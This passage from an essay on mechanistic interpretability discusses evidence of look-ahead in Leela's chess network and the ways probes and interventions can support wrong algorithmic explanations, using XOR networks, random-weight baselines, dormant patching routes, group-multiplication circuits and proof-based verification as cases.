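In the first row, the network plays without search. With more search, the value of the position after the sacrifice gradually outweighs the policy's preference, as in the example with 16 visits.

### When a true claim gives a false prediction

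Someone who knew that the network looks ahead in the queen-sacrifice puzzle might have predicted that it would take on b1. The prediction needs a further assumption, that nothing else in the network outweighs the result of the look-ahead. Here are some invented scores for a network where something does:

| | Sacrifice | Quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from look-ahead | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Contribution from a preference for safety | −2.0 | 0.5 |
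| Total | 1.0 | 1.5 |

This network plays the quiet move, but it does look ahead, and doing so raises the sacrifice's score from −2.0 to 1.0. A probe could find the later move, and patching that move's square would lower the probability of the sacrifice. A real network may combine its calculations in a more complicated way than addition, but its look-ahead can also affect the output without determining which move it plays.

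Stockfish's missed mate refuted the full-width reading because that reading included minimax's rule for choosing a move. The claim that the network looks ahead doesn't include a rule for how what it finds affects its final choice, so a missed mate wouldn't refute it. A mate found on time would support the claim only weakly, since the network might have chosen the same move by recognizing a pattern.

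Sandmann and colleagues describe the forgotten puzzles as problems that the network solves internally and then answers wrongly. That may be too strong, because although some parts of the network carry information about the winning line, its value output for the starting position doesn't reflect a win. It gives the solver an average winning chance of only 21.6% in these positions, against 63.0% in the solved ones. After the correct move, the estimate rises to 75.6%.

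### What would show a tree search

The three studies support the claim that, in many difficult tactical positions, Leela's network represents the solver's later moves and uses that information to choose the first move. The evidence is strong for the third move, varies with the type of position for the fifth, and is weak for the seventh.

None of this shows that the network searches a tree to a definite depth. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line per puzzle and did not claim that the network compares several. Cruz tested two lines but didn't look for a rule, such as minimax, that combines the scores of different replies.

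An intervention on the opponent's replies could test for one. In the small tree from the first section, move A allows the replies a1, worth +0.2 to White, and a2, worth +0.5. Suppose researchers found where a network stores these two scores and could change each separately. Minimax makes different predictions from a network that simply averages the replies:

| Change to the stored scores | Score of A under minimax | Score of A under averaging |
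|---|---|---|
| None | +0.2 | +0.35 |
| Raise a2 to +0.9 | +0.2 | +0.55 |
| Raise a1 to +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Lower a2 to −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 |

The second row is the most informative because Black would never choose a2 while a1 is worse for White, so making a2 even better for White shouldn't matter to a search. If the score of A followed the minimax column in many positions, including kinds that the researchers hadn't used to locate the scores, that would be hard to explain without some form of search. To establish a search depth, they would have to repeat the test for replies further down the line and find that the effect stops at the same ply in quiet and forcing positions. Cruz's results make such a fixed limit unlikely. The practical obstacle is that none of the three studies has located such scores, and they may not exist.

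Researchers have stronger evidence of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Thomas Bush and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), used probes to read a network's planned routes for the player and the boxes. When they changed the activations to represent a different route, the network often followed it. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) traced part of the mechanism in the weights of a similar network. That network extends routes forwards and backwards, and stronger routes suppress weaker ones.

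These Sokoban networks run the same layers several times before each move, so an experimenter can add repetitions. The networks then solve more levels, as one would expect if they were still improving a plan. Leela's network runs through its 15 layers only once per position, so the same test isn't possible without changing the network.

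## How interpretability evidence can support a wrong algorithm

The chess studies paired probes with interventions because a network may contain information it never uses. Interventions are better evidence, but they can also support a false claim about an algorithm. This is easiest to see in networks so small that researchers can check almost every possible explanation.

### Many explanations of one small network

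Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. One of these networks had two hidden layers with three units each. They searched it for explanations in two ways:

- *Circuit first*: find a *circuit*, a subset of the units and connections that gives the right answers without the rest of the network, then work out which logic gate each unit computes.
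- *Algorithm first*: write down a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", then use interchange interventions to find units that store its intermediate results.

The circuit-first search found 85 circuits that made no errors. On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with its activations, or about 45,500 in all. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas. Both fitted, with a total of 159 mappings to the network that passed every interchange intervention.

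Some of the ambiguity comes from units with more than two activation values. Suppose a unit adds the two input bits. To read it as a logic gate, an analyst has to choose a cut-off above which the unit counts as 1.

| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at 0.5 | Cut-off at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gate | | OR | AND |

If a network has two such units, the analyst can call one of them OR and the other AND, or swap the names. XOR is "OR but not AND", so both interpretations fit all four inputs. In one circuit that Méloux and colleagues describe in full, one unit is "not both" and another is "neither" in 12 of the 24 interpretations, and the two gates are swapped in the other 12.

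The totals are higher than the number of different algorithms. For another XOR network, the researchers tested all 56 formulas up to a certain complexity, and four fitted. These four form two pairs, and the formulas in each pair differ only in which state of a unit counts as 1, like the AND gate that is also an OR gate. That leaves two procedures, one of which contains a redundant step.

Even so, the tests can't distinguish between the two. The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. A bigger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its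 last few layers alone, though the researchers acknowledge that large networks may behave differently.

### Finding sentiment in a random network

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because they had tested many small regions without allowing for how many would pass the test by chance.

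*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon experiment with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe could also predict the sentiment with some success, although the network had never learned anything about language.

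Chance correlations are easy to correct for. If an experimenter tests 600 patterns that have nothing to do with sentiment, about 30 will appear to correlate with it at the 5% significance level, so she needs a stricter level when she tests more patterns.

A probe may still succeed when the model's weights are random, so its success can come from something other than what the model learned. Random weights still produce different activations for different words, so a probe can learn that the activations for "dreadful" tend to go with bad reviews.

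The right baseline is therefore a random network, not guessing. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on a trained network and 78% on a random one, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Training accounts for only 7 of the 35 percentage points by which the probe beats guessing. The probe for Leela's third move did well by this standard.

Interventions on random networks can also mislead, as Sutter and colleagues found with their trained translations. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. This is less alarming because those networks did compute the gate, so there was something to explain.

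### Patching a route the network doesn't use

Networks often contain several routes that could produce the same output, including some that ordinary inputs never activate. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that patching a *subspace* can activate one of these unused routes and make it look like the one the network normally uses. A subspace is one or more directions in the space of activations, such as the sum of two units.

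As an example, suppose a chess network has three units that hold the numbers a, b and c. Let f be 1 if a rook can give mate after a sacrifice and −1 if it can't. On every ordinary position, a and c equal f and b is 0. The network plays the sacrifice if c + 3b is positive, so a never affects its choice, and on ordinary positions only c does.

An experimenter who examines only a and b will notice that a + b always equals f. She patches that sum with its value from a position with no mate and leaves a − b unchanged.

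| | a | b | c | Output, c + 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base position, with a mate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source position, without a mate | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base with a + b patched | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Base with a + b set to 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Base with both a and b patched | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The claim that the network stores f in a + b and uses it to choose a move is false, because the patch works only by giving b a value that it never has in an ordinary game. The patch still makes the network reject the sacrifice, as it would if the claim were true. Setting the sum to 0 has the same effect, which suggests that the network depends on the sum. A probe would also read f from the sum perfectly.

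The last row shows the mistake, because when the experimenter copies both units whole, b keeps its normal value of 0 and the patch has no effect. Jenner and colleagues avoided this mistake by patching all the numbers for a square. Their patches still mixed activations from two positions, which could in principle activate some other unused route.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published a reply to Makelov's paper in 2024. Méloux and colleagues say one argument in the reply was that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the network, and they think the dispute is resolved once each side says what its explanation is for. In the invented network, the experimenter can control the move with a + b, but she would be wrong to say that the network normally chooses its moves that way.

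### Two accounts of group multiplication

A more serious disagreement concerned networks that had learned to combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing any two in sequence has the same effect as one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a *group*. The networks receive two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the result of doing y and then x.

Each network has one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y. If the sum is positive, the unit passes it on, which raises or lowers the score of each of the 120 possible answers. The network chooses the answer with the highest score.

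In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks multiply matrices, which are square tables of numbers. One can assign a matrix to every rearrangement so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. In their account, the network converts x and y to matrices, multiplies them, and picks the answer whose matrix matches the product.

In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that the network works by elimination. Each unit corresponds to a set of rearrangements called a *coset*, such as all those that move object 1 to place 3. If the combined rearrangement is in the set, the unit stays inactive. Otherwise it activates and lowers the score of every rearrangement in the set.

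Elimination could work with one unit for each of the 25 combinations of an object and a place, where an active unit lowers the score of every answer that includes its combination. The units for the five combinations in the right answer are silent, so no unit lowers its score. The other 20 units are active. Every wrong answer puts at least two objects in the wrong places, so at least two active units lower its score.

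Stander and colleagues supported their account with interventions. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then tried the same interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where counting starts again at 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets are single numbers and the whole set, so these networks can't be using the elimination method. This is how accurate the two kinds of network were after each change:

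| Change to the network | Rearrangements | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for x | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both x and y | 100% | 99.69% |
| Pass on every sum as a positive number | 100% | 99.88% |

The results point in the same direction in both columns. They are consistent with elimination, but another method would have produced them too. The interventions did test the coset account, since a different result might have refuted it, but they could not single it out as the correct one.

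### How much accuracy an explanation can prove

Wu and colleagues therefore used a harder test. They wrote a program, which they call a verifier, that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and calculates an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. It works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other in the idealised network.
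3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible error.

Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points in the idealised network. If each real score can be off by at most 0.8, the right answer might lose 0.8 and its rival gain 0.8. That still leaves a lead of 0.4, so the verifier counts the input as proven. If each score can be off by up to 1.2, the lead could become −0.4, and the input doesn't count, even if the real network gets it right.

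A good fit is easier to achieve because fit is usually measured as an average. An explanation that accounts for 95% of the variation in the weights may look convincing, but the other 5% could determine which answer the model gives. The verifier, by contrast, has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. It also checks the explanation against the weights, so a false explanation can't raise the result above the true accuracy.

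The explanation must also save time. Running a network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements proves its accuracy but requires no understanding of how it works. A verifier can be faster only by using some regularity in the network that the explanation describes.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the rearrangement task. All had a true accuracy of 100%, but with the coset explanation the verifier couldn't prove an accuracy above 0% for any of them. The explanation specifies when a unit is silent but not how active it is otherwise. The verifier therefore couldn't rule out that a unit was nearly silent for most other inputs too, in which case it would eliminate very little. The matrix explanation was also incomplete, because Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden units carry out the multiplication.

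The new explanation fills both gaps. For the simplest kind of circuit, it gives each of the five places a fixed number t. The network has a unit for every combination of an object j and a place i, which computes

```
t(the place that x moves to i)  −  t(the place where y puts j)
```

and passes on the difference if it is positive. If doing y and then x takes j to i, both terms refer to the same place. The difference is 0 and the unit is silent, as Stander and colleagues had observed. When the effects of all 25 units on a possible answer z are added up, the formula that Wu and colleagues give reduces to

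```
score of z  =  constant − sum over places k of ReLU( t(w(k)) − t(k) )

where w means: undo y, do z, undo x
```

If z is the right answer, w returns every object to its original place, so the sum is 0. If the places all have different numbers, any other z leaves at least one object in a higher-numbered place than before, so it scores less. For example, with three places numbered 1, 2 and 4, swapping the objects in the first two lowers the score by 1, and every other mistake lowers it by 2 or 3.

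The score depends only on w, so the right answer has the same lead for every x and y. The verifier can work out that lead from one pair of inputs instead of 14,400. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

With this explanation, the verifier proved an average accuracy of 50.4%. The proven accuracy was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The researchers looked at the weights and found that 45 of the networks didn't fit the explanation. In some, t varied from unit to unit, and in others, some units were missing. Among the 55 that did fit, the average proven accuracy was 91.7%.

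Two networks can have the same design and training task and still work differently. A general claim about how these networks multiply would have been wrong for nearly half of them, whichever of the three explanations it used.

Both sides in the original dispute were partly right. All 100 networks had the features that Chughtai and Stander had each noticed in individual units, and Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights have both features only if they take the form that the new explanation requires. The earlier accounts lacked a full description of how the units work together. Because both papers had passed peer review, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the case in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* to argue for continuous public review of interpretability results.

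A result of 0% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Wu and colleagues had to make an informal explanation precise before they could test it, and a different precise version might have proved more. A result near 100% is much stronger evidence but hard to obtain. For Leela's network, it would require explaining nearly everything that can change the network's choice of move, and the chess studies explain only a small part.

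### What the remedies rule out

Researchers can test their methods on a network whose algorithm they already know. They write a program, then set the network's weights by hand or with a compiler so that it runs the program. If a method identifies a different algorithm, it has failed. Jonas and Kording did much the same when they applied the methods of neuroscience to a processor. The invented network with a dormant route could be used in the same way to expose a careless use of patching. Success is less informative than failure because compiled networks are usually much tidier than trained ones, and a method that works on them may fail when every unit has several functions.

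Random-network baselines help identify results that don't depend on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more than one kind. Randomising all the weights shows what the network's architecture and the input produce without training, while randomising one block shows whether a result depends on what that block has learned. Partly trained networks can show when a procedure appears during training. But a baseline can't distinguish between two algorithms that both fit the trained network and fail on the random one.

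Another safeguard is to fix the passing score before the experiment. If a researcher decides afterwards that 90% agreement is enough, almost any result can count as a success. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, combines a fixed threshold with a guarantee about sampling error. The simplest version says that with 95% confidence, the true score lies within

```
√( ln 40 / 2n )
```

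of the score observed in n random tests. After 1,000 tests the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A network that agreed with the algorithm in 97% of them could have a true score as low as 92.7%, so it would not pass a threshold of 95%.

That formula assumes the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. If she keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, she needs a wider margin. In the simplest version, that margin is 9.5 points after 1,000 tests. A more efficient method reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments. Some apparent differences between interpretability methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

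The guarantee applies only to the kind of intervention that the researcher has specified. Swapping a tenth of a network's internal variables is a milder test than swapping half of them, so a score on one test is weak evidence about the other. The guarantee also doesn't address the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. An XOR network has four possible inputs and therefore only 16 pairs of base and source. Even when an experimenter runs all 16, which eliminates sampling error, several explanations score 100%.

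Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which an experimental result would establish the causal claim. For activation patching they list three:

- The chosen components include every route that matters.
- The patch doesn't activate a dormant route.
- The measured output reflects the property that the claim is about.

They also ask researchers to test at least one assumption and say how the conclusion would change if it were false. In the invented chess network, writing down the assumption about dormant routes would have given the experimenter a reason to patch both units whole. Stating an assumption lets other people check it, though it may still be false.

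Lin and Liu looked for a section on such assumptions in ten well-known papers, which were not a random sample, and found none. In eight of those papers, the researchers treated a good score, at least in part, as if it were enough to establish the cause. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in 30 more papers, but the people who checked those saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one.

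### Explanations that only have to be useful

Some researchers think an explanation doesn't have to identify the one true algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a version of this view, in which explanations are simplified models that people use to predict and control a network. Two incompatible explanations can then both be acceptable, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but predict the same motion.

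Many of the claims that people need in practice can hold even if the proposed algorithm is wrong. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in Leela's network and made it find sacrifices it had missed. That result stands whether or not the network has a "preference for safety" in any deeper sense. The claim that the network tends to miss mates that begin with a sacrifice also stands, as long as predictions based on it remain correct.

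Someone who holds this view can't claim to know which procedure the network uses when nobody interferes. They can say that minimax is a useful summary of the network's moves, but not that the network compares the opponent's replies and takes the lowest score. Likewise, "the engine extends forcing lines" would only summarise the engine's behaviour, although anyone can look up that rule in Stockfish's code.

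Usefulness is also hard to establish, because a wrong explanation can work for one purpose and fail for another. The experimenter with the invented network can steer it by changing a + b. But if she deleted both units to stop it from using information about the mate, nothing would happen, because the network gets that information from c.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, accept that explanations should help people repair models and predict their failures, but argue that this requires falsifiable claims. In one of their examples, a model translating English into Spanish has to give "doctor" a gender. Suppose that all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then be responding to either the profession or the person's sex.

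On the training data, the explanation that the neuron responds to profession and the explanation that it responds to sex make the same predictions and suggest the same interventions. If the neuron responds to profession, the model is biased and an engineer might want to suppress it. If it responds to sex, suppressing it could make the model mistranslate "the doctor is the man", which needs the masculine form. To find out which explanation is right, the engineer has to test the neuron on women who are doctors and men who aren't.
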